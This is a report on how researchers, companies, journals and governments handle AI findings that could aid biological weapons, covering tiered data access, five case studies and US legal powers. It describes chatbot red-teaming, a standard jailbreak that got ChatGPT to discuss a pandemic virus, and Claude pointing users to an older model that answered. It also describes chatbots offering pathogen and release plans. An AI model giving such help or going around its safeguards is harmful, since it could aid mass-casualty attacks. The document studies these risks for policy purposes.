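This evidence has limits. A harmless protein may be easier or harder to redesign than a toxin. "Not reliably" allows for an occasional success, and an attacker may need only one. Three of the study's authors had also worked on the original project, so it was not an independent check. NIST's website lists *Science* as the outlet, but the Paraphrase team was still citing the study as a preprint in July 2026.

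That same month, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the patched software had largely held up in a harder test. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

The laboratory results also came late for the review. The NIST team posted its preprint in May 2025, about a year and a half after McKelvey gave his advice. For most of that time, the authors and the people they consulted had to decide how much to withhold without knowing whether the designs would work as toxins.

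### The argument over what to publish

By Wittmann's account, the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what the paper should contain and how to release it. The Tech describes weeks of deliberations with government agencies and biosecurity experts, which may refer only to the formal meetings. Wittmann's account is the better guide to how long the whole process took.

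The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations, policy experts and technical specialists, including officials from several countries. Alexanian said she heard two opposing views expressed very strongly. Some people thought scientists should never share this kind of information because the consequences of engineered biology could be so catastrophic. Others said nobody could build defences unless researchers shared it. Horvitz recalled that even those who favoured openness accepted that details could help someone cause harm.

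A developer of screening software who wants to improve on the patches needs examples of what the old software missed, but the same examples would save work for someone trying to get past it. A summary of the results could not meet the developer's need. No neutral body could rule on whether to share the examples, so the team had to decide among themselves.

The December 2024 preprint described the weakness, the process and the average detection rate after the patches, but cautiously left out much of the supporting information. It was still more concrete than many earlier warnings about AI and biology. In January 2025, Alexanian discussed it with scientists who had signed voluntary commitments on responsible protein design. They found it more convincing than other papers they had read about the risks because it included data. Alexanian thought those papers often contained little data because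 their authors feared creating an information hazard.

That reaction is evidence that secrecy can make a warning less credible, because readers who cannot see the data have to trust the person giving it. If scientists and companies do not believe the warning, they may not pay for the repair, and withholding the details will have protected very little.

The peer reviewers at *Science* raised a different objection. The manuscript withheld some sensitive details and explained why, but the reviewers wanted some of them anyway. This was a normal request, because scientific reviewers are supposed to check that other researchers could repeat the work. Horvitz told The Tech that replication by bad actors was exactly what the team was trying to avoid.

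It is unclear whether *Science* formally rejected the paper at this stage. The Tech reports that the journal turned down the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce the study. On the podcast, Horvitz said only that the reviewers asked for more. Journals sometimes decline a manuscript and later consider a revised one, which authors may remember as either a rejection or a request for changes. In both accounts, the reviewers did not accept the version with the details removed, and the team had to find another arrangement.

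The authors went through the material piece by piece, asking what exactly they feared someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. They restored material when they thought publishing it would add little or nothing to the risk. Alexanian said that anyone who compares the preprint with the final paper will see that a lot of information was put back.

The restored material seems to have included the document that began the project. Horvitz said that the ricin study is now part of the appendix to the *Science* paper. That study is apparently the paper McKelvey had advised him not to distribute two years earlier. McKelvey's advice may still have been right, because major suppliers had the weakness in October 2023 and had fixed most of it by October 2025. Fixing the weakness that a document describes can make it reasonable to publish, nearly unchanged,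 even if it was once too dangerous to circulate.

### How IBBIS controls the rest

The authors decided that releasing the remaining items might make misuse easier. They proposed leaving these out of the paper but letting approved researchers apply for them, and took the idea to IBBIS, which helped turn it into a working scheme. *Science* accepted the arrangement. Nobody had been able to set up such a system in time for the H5N1 papers. The Paraphrase authors had about a year and a half to do so, and their work did not involve a dangerous virus.

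Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material:

| Tier | What it contains | Why the team restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | The redesigned proteins | Could spare someone the work of producing them |
| Sequences with screening results | The same proteins, with a record of whether the software flagged each one | Could make misuse quite a bit easier than the sequences alone |
| Code | The software pipeline, for researchers who want to reproduce the results or build better screening | Could give someone a prepared version of the whole process |

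The team thought each tier might help someone who meant harm, but did not claim that releasing any of them would lead to widespread misuse.

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The authors modelled this vetting on the customer checks that DNA suppliers already carry out. Alexanian described the approach as looking for reasons to keep people out rather than reasons to let them in. Most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it. Those without an affiliation can explain why. IBBIS gives refused applicants a list of reasons, and they can reply if they think the reasons are mistaken.

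The right to an explanation is useful because this kind of vetting can easily favour well-known universities in rich countries. A capable researcher at an institution the committee has never heard of at least learns what the objection was. The drawback is that the reasons may also teach a dishonest applicant what to change. The authors evidently judged that fairness to honest applicants mattered more.

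Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with terms suited to the material they receive and a promise not to disclose it. The agreement can deter a careless or self-interested user, but it cannot undo a leak, so most of the protection comes from vetting applicants beforehand.

The scheme also has to outlast its designers, and Microsoft's post sets out three provisions for this. Once the risk has subsided, IBBIS can "declassify" material, which means lifting the scheme's own restrictions, not a government classification. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, a trusted organisation will take over. An endowment pays for storing and distributing the material and running the programme indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea of a permanent endowment from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

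An endowment frees IBBIS from raising money each year to guard the study's data. It also means that IBBIS was funded by the people whose findings it restricts, and Alexanian co-wrote the paper and is a senior member of IBBIS's staff. Nothing suggests that this has affected a decision. But a researcher who wanted the data to challenge the study's conclusions would be applying to a body with ties to the people who wrote it. An independent route of appeal would make the arrangement more credible.

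Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. He credited Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, and the editors Michael Funk and Valda Vinson. Vinson had told the National Academies workshop that journals had no good general solution for such papers. The IBBIS scheme solves the problem for one paper, and it relied on a company with money to endow it and a non-profit willing to run it.

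Wittmann and colleagues used the arrangement again for the follow-up study of July 2026, keeping the sensitive data out of the publication and directing readers to IBBIS. Because the team was largely the same, this shows that the arrangement can be repeated, but not yet that others want it. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was talking to other groups with potentially hazardous data about doing something similar.

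A year after the launch, neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have asked for the Paraphrase data, how long they waited or how many requests the committee turned down. Alexanian had said she hoped a number of people would get access, and that those who didn't would explain what had gone wrong. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers who build screening software are getting the data they need.

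## What have other teams published, withheld and told governments?

The Paraphrase team could take its result to companies that could fix the weakness, and had the money to set up a scheme for sharing the data afterwards. Most other teams have lacked such companies, the money, or both. Five cases between 2022 and 2026 show what they did instead. The earliest is from chemistry, but it raised most of the questions that later came up in biology.

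### A drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how someone could misuse such tools. The researchers had never considered this. To prepare, they had one of their models search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them as it normally would. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the team's software predicted would be more toxic than publicly known agents.

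*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, described new molecules generated by a drug-design model. Nobody had made or tested them, so the work showed how easily someone could redirect such a model but left open whether the molecules were toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, makes this distinction clearly.

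Ekins, the company's chief executive, describes the review in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, slides on the National Academies' website. Spiez read and approved the manuscript before the authors submitted it. The authors had already cut sensitive details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Spiez was a sensible choice because its staff understood chemical weapons, but it was not fully independent. It had commissioned the talk, and one of the four authors, Cédric Invernizzi, worked there.

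Readers never got the details of the method, but two named peer reviewers at *Nature Machine Intelligence* could see them and check the method on readers' behalf. This avoided the dispute that the Paraphrase team later had with the reviewers at *Science*. The arrangement needed no vetting committee or endowment, but it left later researchers with no formal way to apply for the removed details.

The US government seems to have become involved late. Ekins's list of people who took an interest begins with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022, the month the paper appeared. Defence researchers, the FBI and the State Department followed. He mentions no American agency that read the manuscript beforehand, although the National Institutes of Health had helped to fund the research. After five months of review, the journal accidentally released the paper before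 telling the authors, so they could hardly have timed a warning to officials.

The paper attracted attention around the world. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, King's College London, presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and noted that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. This is a good argument about the marginal risk from the list of molecules, because a new poison adds little for someone who could not make an existing one. It does not address the concern that other drug-design models could do the same, which was the main reason for publishing the paper.

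Ekins later questioned in his slides whether publication should have happened at all, though he credited it with getting more people to discuss dual use. He now recommends weighing benefits and risks before such a project starts, since in this case the molecules were already on the company's server by the time Spiez saw the manuscript.

### Telling the White House about chatbots

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, briefed White House officials on what chatbots would tell someone who asked about biological weapons, but he did not publish the answers.

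The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a similar scene. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box into a White House meeting on biological risks. This may have been Casagrande's briefing, since the year and subject match, but the newspaper does not name the colleague.

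Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, hired Gryphon to find out whether Claude would give harmful biological information, and published only a summary of the findings. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a blog post from July 2023, describes more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts. Claude could sometimes produce accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small at that point but growing quickly, and that it could become real within two to three years. It withheld the details, which it called "highly sensitive", but said it was briefing governments and other AI companies and trying out a process through which they could report such risks to each other.

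Casagrande (2023) described the method in more detail to a Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team then put more than a dozen questions to versions of the model that imitated its performance months or a year earlier, repeating them 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse.

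Casagrande said that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low. This was probably the most useful thing he could publish, because officials could learn from it that a reassuring result would soon be out of date, and it revealed nothing about weapons. He also acknowledged that the tests could not show how much chatbots helped beyond an internet search or a library, and that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish this.

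Sceptics focused on that gap. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) argued that there was not enough evidence that chatbots raised the risk. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that an AI model cannot replace hands-on laboratory knowledge. Casagrande replied that the models were far more capable at science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to discuss the findings further, so readers had to judge between the experts without seeing the evidence.

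Officials may have been more persuaded. At the end of October 2023 the White House issued an executive order on AI that called for safeguards against engineering dangerous biological materials, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons". In a speech the following May, President Biden's homeland security adviser said that chatbots might let more people with less scientific training do dangerous work (Sherwood-Randall 2024). The timing is consistent with the briefing having influenced officials, but several companies and think tanks were giving the same warning, and neither the order nor the speech has a documented link to Casagrande.

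Anthropic's forecast has proved fairly accurate by the company's own later judgement. In May 2025, slightly under two years after the blog post, Claude Opus 4 triggered the company's strictest protections for the first time because of the help it could give novices, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication.

A private briefing is quick and exposes little, but its effect depends on who attends and whether they stay in government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House biosecurity team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to three former officials. The administration also revoked the 2023 order. Although a White House official told The New York Times that some staff at the National Security Council and several agencies still focused on biodefence, a researcher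 with a similar finding in 2026 would have had fewer people to brief.

Casagrande also stated that Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse AI companies should prevent, and that one scenario they identified was a chatbot reconstructing information removed from sensitive scientific documents. In the H5N1 dispute, some experts in Geneva thought that a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the missing methods. If a chatbot can do this for a less knowledgeable reader, redaction gives less protection, and for a shorter time.

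### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers of biological AI models can withhold an ability from the model itself, before they have any dangerous result to describe. EvolutionaryScale sought an expert review and removed viral data from the training material before releasing its protein-design model ESM3. The Evo 2 developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

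Anyone who downloads a model can test how badly it handles viral proteins, and so get some idea of whether the exclusion worked. Expert review is harder to check. Unless the developer publishes the experts' names, questions and advice, readers know only that the experts were consulted, not whether they asked for changes or whether the company made them.

The team that used Evo models to design bacteriophages also limited the danger by choosing viruses that do not infect people. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on reviewing risks and benefits early, notes that the work still raised concerns about similar methods being applied to small viruses with pandemic potential. Withholding the phage sequences would not have addressed those concerns, because a malicious user would need the method rather than the sequences.

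It is unclear whom the phage team consulted. The New York Times quoted one of its leaders, the Stanford computational biologist Brian Hie, and mentioned no outside review, but the article was mainly about chatbots, so the omission is weak evidence that none took place. Hie said that the latest version of Evo could design proteins to fight cancer but also had the potential to invent lethal toxins that no one has seen before.

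Scientists have welcomed the medical promise of these models, and the main criticism is that excluding viral data from them may not work as a precaution for long. War on the Rocks reports that users added back viral data that one model's developers had excluded within weeks of its release in 2024. Urbina and colleagues, by contrast, could keep the withheld part of their method on their own computers.

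### A company report with parts removed

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of the dangers of its own models. The February edition, *Risk Report* (2026), was the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. It has one section on known chemical and biological weapons and another on new ones. The public version omits at least one appendix, which the table of contents lists only as redacted. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the chemical and biological material without redactions.

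Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and that from new ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups create new weapons or give novices enough help to do so. It considered the risk from known weapons acceptable because of its protections. These include filters that block dangerous answers as they are produced, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model.

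Anthropic assesses both the total risk if every developer behaved as it does and the "marginal" risk that its own systems add. It measures marginal risk against other AI companies' models instead of public information. If several companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that it adds little risk. Assessing total risk as well guards against overlooking the risk these models pose together.

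An outside reader can confirm only part of this. Anyone can see what Anthropic concluded, which protections it claims to have and where it removed an appendix, and anyone can test whether Claude refuses a dangerous question. But the public summary doesn't show whether the expert tests were hard enough, how carefully Anthropic vets the users it exempts from the filters, or whether the redacted pages would change a reader's assessment, so readers depend on the reviewer to judge those things.

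SecureBio's published principles for assessing AI models address the most obvious ways a company could use redaction to protect itself. SecureBio withholds material that would be hazardous to publish, which it identifies by checking a reference set called BioTIER or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. This helps readers, who cannot tell from a redaction whether it hides hazardous information, a trade secret or a poor result.

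SecureBio's independence has limits, however. It discloses any funding and does not accept money that depends on the results, but it sometimes charges companies for its costs. According to the third-party summary *SecureBio*, it also helped develop several of the biological tests that Anthropic used on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Few organisations have the expertise to write such tests, so some overlap between those who write them and those who review the results is hard to avoid. But SecureBio may be assessing conclusions that rest partly on its own work, and it is less likely than an outsider to notice flaws in the tests.

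Reviews of other parts of Anthropic's reporting show that outside reviewers with access to non-public material can disagree in public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used such material to review the section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR (2026) said it would publish another review if changes in the final public version affected its opinion. METR (2026) also received an unredacted copy of a separate report on sabotage by AI models and published its reviews of two successive versions. Readers who cannot see the withheld material can put more trust in a favourable review if unfavourable ones are also published.

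Even a good reviewer may miss problems that a company has not noticed or has left out of its report. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and involved around 50,000 people. The filters were therefore still off on those platforms in February 2026, when Anthropic's summary listed them among its main protections. The summary mentioned exemptions for vetted users, but nobody could have guessed the scale from it. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to inspect the systems as well as read the report.

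Better reporting can give the public some of the information that reviewers have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report the results of dangerous-capability tests, starting with chemistry and biology. The standard is meant to let the public see what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results informed the developer's decisions. A developer can explain all three without publishing the test questions. For instance, it can state how many experts took part, what help the model had, what score would have caused concern and how it would have responded.

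STREAM is a reporting standard, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still run a weak test, but outsiders are more likely to notice the weakness. Staff of both SecureBio and METR helped write the standard. They know from experience what companies leave out, but they also help set the expectations that their own organisations then apply.

Anthropic has since changed its rules on redaction, according to an article on the investor site Webull. The company must now disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and may divide an unredacted review among several outside reviewers. A biologist could then read the biology and a security specialist the rest, though perhaps nobody outside the company would see the whole report.

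The company also sought outside readers for a 154-page report on people who had misused Claude, which it published in September 2026. Five of the case studies concerned researchers doing advanced biology that could have contributed to weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of biosecurity preparedness in the Obama administration, read the report before its release. She told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the report offered real-world evidence for the fear that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI. Such evidence is hard to get elsewhere because only the company can see the conversations.

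### Scientists take their transcripts to a newspaper

The experts AI companies hire to test their models usually report to the company. But in April 2026, several of them shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times, some from models that anyone could use.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government, described testing a product for an AI company before release. The chatbot explained how to make a dangerous pathogen harder to treat and offered a plan for releasing it. Relman said it answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some safeguards after his report, but he thought they were insufficient. Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Another scientist, who asked for anonymity because he feared for his career, had used a Google tool that gave him 8,000 words of instructions for making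 a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the instructions were partly wrong but could still have helped someone significantly.

The scientists and the newspaper decided between them what to leave out. The article omits the names of the most sensitive pathogens and the steps involved, and Esvelt considered some conversations too dangerous to share at all. Relman also withheld the name of the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker, which kept the public from learning which company had, in his view, done too little. A team can argue that restricting a DNA sequence protects everyone, but that argument is much harder to make for withholding a product's name.

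For expert review, the newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure American laboratories, thought logistical advice could help skilled biologists, because they often struggle to turn a virus into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios of Mount Sinai doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus with a chatbot's help, but he too worried about experienced users.

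OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and found the information publicly available and harmless. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said that plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act.

The claim that the information was already public may well be true of each fact, but it is a less convincing reply to Kuhn, who was concerned about help with refining a plan. A chatbot can gather scattered facts and answer follow-up questions about them. Sanderford's reply is stronger because it is about whether the whole answer would be useful. Testing that would require a trial; reading transcripts would not be enough. Readers of the article could not judge either way because they saw only short descriptions.

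Google said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus instructions. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that it would not discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When reporters asked about the same threat, Claude refused but suggested an older version, which answered. Sanderford said the company offers older models because they are less likely to give harmful information.

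The reporters also tested whether the 2023 warning had led to a fix. When they used a standard jailbreak, a prompt known to get past a chatbot's safeguards, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus from the White House demonstration. Officials had known about that example for nearly three years, but they could not change the chatbot themselves, and no single patch fixes this kind of weakness.

Esvelt and his colleagues worried that press coverage could give attackers ideas, but hoped it would push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had private channels, but he evidently did not think they were enough. A newspaper can put pressure on companies without waiting for a journal or a government, but the scientists lost some control over the presentation. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.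 OpenAI denies the claim.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Finding | Who was consulted | Withheld | Published | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | AI proposed thousands of potentially toxic molecules | Spiez Laboratory, editor and peer reviewers | Details of the method | Journal comment | Wide official interest; a critic saw little new danger |
| Chatbot briefing, 2023 | Chatbots gave some accurate answers about biological weapons | White House officials, Anthropic | Questions and answers | Two general summaries | Officials repeated the concern; sceptics wanted evidence |
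| ESM3 and Evo | AI can design new proteins and phage genomes | Experts for ESM3; unclear for the phage work | Viral training data | Models and results | Medical promise; worry about other viruses and restored data |
| Anthropic risk report, 2026 | Company rated its weapons risks low or very low | SecureBio | At least one appendix | Redacted report | METR disputed a separate section; a gap in the filters emerged later |
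| Chatbot transcripts, 2026 | Chatbots gave advice on pathogens and attacks | AI companies, seven experts chosen by the newspaper | Pathogen names, steps, one product's name | News article | Companies denied that the chats enabled harm; some tightened filters |

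## What can a national security council or other government office do about an unpublished finding?

No White House office can order a private researcher to withhold a paper. The National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advise the president and coordinate agencies, so the NSC official who discouraged the Paraphrase team from distributing its ricin study in 2023 was only giving advice. Other parts of the US government have binding powers over publication, but most of these apply to people who have taken government money, signed a government agreement, sent controlled information abroad or applied for a patent. A privately funded team that works only on computers may have done none of these things.

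### What the White House offices do in practice

The two offices are useful mainly for their staff's knowledge and their contacts in other agencies. Officials who read intelligence can compare a finding with what the government knows about groups seeking biological weapons, although secrecy may stop them from telling the researcher the result. They can also bring together the agencies that would have to respond. A weakness in DNA screening, for example, concerns the health department, which writes guidance for suppliers; the FBI, which investigates suspicious customers; and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. No single federal authority has ever been responsible for biological security, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, which relays a Washington Post report. Under President Biden, the White House team coordinated agencies whose mandates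 overlapped.

A well-connected official can also introduce a researcher to whoever can fix the problem, which matters most to a small laboratory without Microsoft's contacts. If nobody can fix it, the official can do little except advise on what to release.

That advice can have more influence than its legal status suggests. Researchers may assume that the official knows of a threat they don't, and a university scientist may not want to annoy a government that pays for the laboratory. The advice also leaves little public trace. The NSC publishes no organisation chart and its staff need no Senate approval, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?*. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal documents, covers OSTP but not the NSC. Outsiders cannot yet obtain the NSC's own account of the 2023 conversation, so they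 have to rely on what Horvitz remembers.

### Where a researcher can take a finding

No US office appears to offer a public, standing channel for a scientist who wants to report a dangerous finding before publishing it, though some existing channels come close. Every FBI field office has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator whom DNA suppliers can call about a suspicious order, but the coordinator's job is to investigate people, not to advise on manuscripts. Scientists with federal grants can go through their institution to the agency that funds them. AI companies can talk to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. None of these channels fits a researcher with no federal grant who finds a weakness in screening software.

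The US government has done more to arrange early access to AI models than to papers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which AI companies can voluntarily give the government access to some of their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order requires no licence or advance clearance for a new model, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The arrangement provides no new government contact for an outside team that discovers something dangerous about a model after its release.

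In late 2026, a researcher who took a finding to the White House would have found few specialists there. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state, as national security adviser, Michael Kratsios as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sara Brenner as head of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. It lists the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. Under Rubio, Rachel Idowu is the National Security Council's director of bioresponse. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* describes the appointments of Brenner and Idowu in July 2026 mainly as a response to disease outbreaks, including Ebola. Former officials praised both women's experience but said two people were not enough to do the work.

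The pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none by the end of June 2025. NOTUS reports that the administration had appointed Gerald Parker to lead it. According to Think Global Health, the appointment never took effect, and Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response until he resigned in July 2025. This second account, which explains how the confusion arose, is probably right. In all, as many as thirty White House staff worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*.

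The Washington Post reported that they were replaced by a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher and two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field. A fellow without a clearance could not have checked a finding against classified intelligence, and that check is one of the best reasons to consult the White House. A spokesperson told the Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing". The Daily Beast also reports that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, so a large company could still get officials to listen.

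Raj Panjabi wants the government to depend less on such personal contacts. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. At present, whoever receives a warning decides case by case whether it is serious enough to act on.

### Classification, contracts and security clearances

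Classification makes it a crime for people entrusted with information to disclose it, but officials cannot classify a finding just because it alarms them. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or has produced, or that someone else produced for it. The order therefore does not cover the findings of a private laboratory that used its own money and no classified material. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

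Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about their design and manufacture as "Restricted Data", and the government has long held that this category includes such information no matter who produced it. On that view, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created secret information without dealing with the government. No American law does the same for biology. Congress could pass one, but the law would have to distinguish dangerous knowledge of pathogens from the knowledge that doctors and vaccine developers use every day.

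Contracts give the government more control, because it can set conditions on research it buys. A standard Defense Department clause stops contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without approval, though it exempts fundamental research. Grants usually leave scientists free to publish, in line with the 1985 directive NSDD-189. An agency that dislikes a paper can decline to fund the team's next project, but this gives it no leverage over teams that don't seek its funding. Even the stricter funding rules of July 2026 do not restrict most purely computational research.

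The strictest agreements bind individuals. People who are given access to some kinds of classified information must submit later writing on related subjects for review, often for life. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), after the former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the end of the Vietnam War without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but the Court still let the government take his earnings from it. A private researcher who accepts a clearance to discuss a finding with officials could take on a similar duty, so it is worth having a lawyer read any agreement before signing it.

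### Export controls and their exemption for published research

US export rules apply to private researchers as well as government contractors. The Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain technology abroad or to share it with some foreign nationals inside the United States. This includes technology for producing a short list of pathogens and toxins. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counted only about 150 distinct items on the export-control and domestic lists together.

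The rules also exempt published information, meaning information that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. The exemption covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. Under these American rules, Ron Fouchier could have sent his bird flu paper to a journal abroad without the licence that the Dutch government demanded. The exemption largely prevents the government from using export controls to block publication of an ordinary in silico paper.

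The export-control exemption for published information can work against careful researchers. If a team shares its most sensitive sequences only with vetted applicants, it has not published them, so the exemption may no longer apply. Sending the sequences to an approved scientist in another country could then require a licence if the underlying technology is on the control list, although posting the same file publicly would not. The rule can therefore favour the riskier choice in biosecurity, though it makes sense for trade secrets and weapons parts.

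The government can also narrow the exemption, as it did for guns. In 2013 the State Department used its separate rules on arms exports to make a private company, Defense Distributed, take down computer files for a 3D-printed pistol. When the Commerce Department took over regulating the export of many firearms in 2020, it wrote a rule that keeps certain machine-ready gun files under export control even if someone posts them online. Officials could try to write a similar rule for DNA sequences that are ready for a synthesis machine. Of the powers discussed here, export control would be the easiest to extend to private computational work, though a court would have to decide whether such a rule violated freedom of speech.

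### Patent secrecy orders

Defence and security agencies can inspect patent applications. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government funded none of the work. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who ignores it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

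In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after he applied to patent an encryption device he had designed. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. A biotechnology company could receive one if it tried to patent a new protein-design method. But the patent office can issue these orders only for patent applications, and a team that just wants to publish has no reason to file one.

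### Asking a court to stop publication

If none of these powers applies, the government can ask a judge to forbid publication. American courts call such an order a prior restraint, and the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press makes one very hard to obtain. In 1971 the government tried to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three, holding that there is a heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would have needed to be sure publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

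The government did once succeed in blocking publication, in a case much closer to dangerous science. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public sources. The judge thought that allowing publication by mistake could contribute to nuclear war, and he could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government seek such orders. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed much the same information, so the higher courts never ruled on it.

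A biological finding would be harder to suppress because no equivalent law supports the request. The government would also have to learn of the paper in time and show that publishing it would cause grave harm soon. A design that nobody has made is weak evidence of such harm. With the redesigned toxins of 2023, officials would have had to argue that the sequences were deadly before any laboratory had tested the method. A paper with clear instructions for making a known pandemic virus would give a judge a stronger reason to act.

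In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling does not settle how a judge would treat model weights or a file of DNA sequences. The government could argue that these work more like parts of a machine than like speech, which would be much harder to argue about a scientific article.

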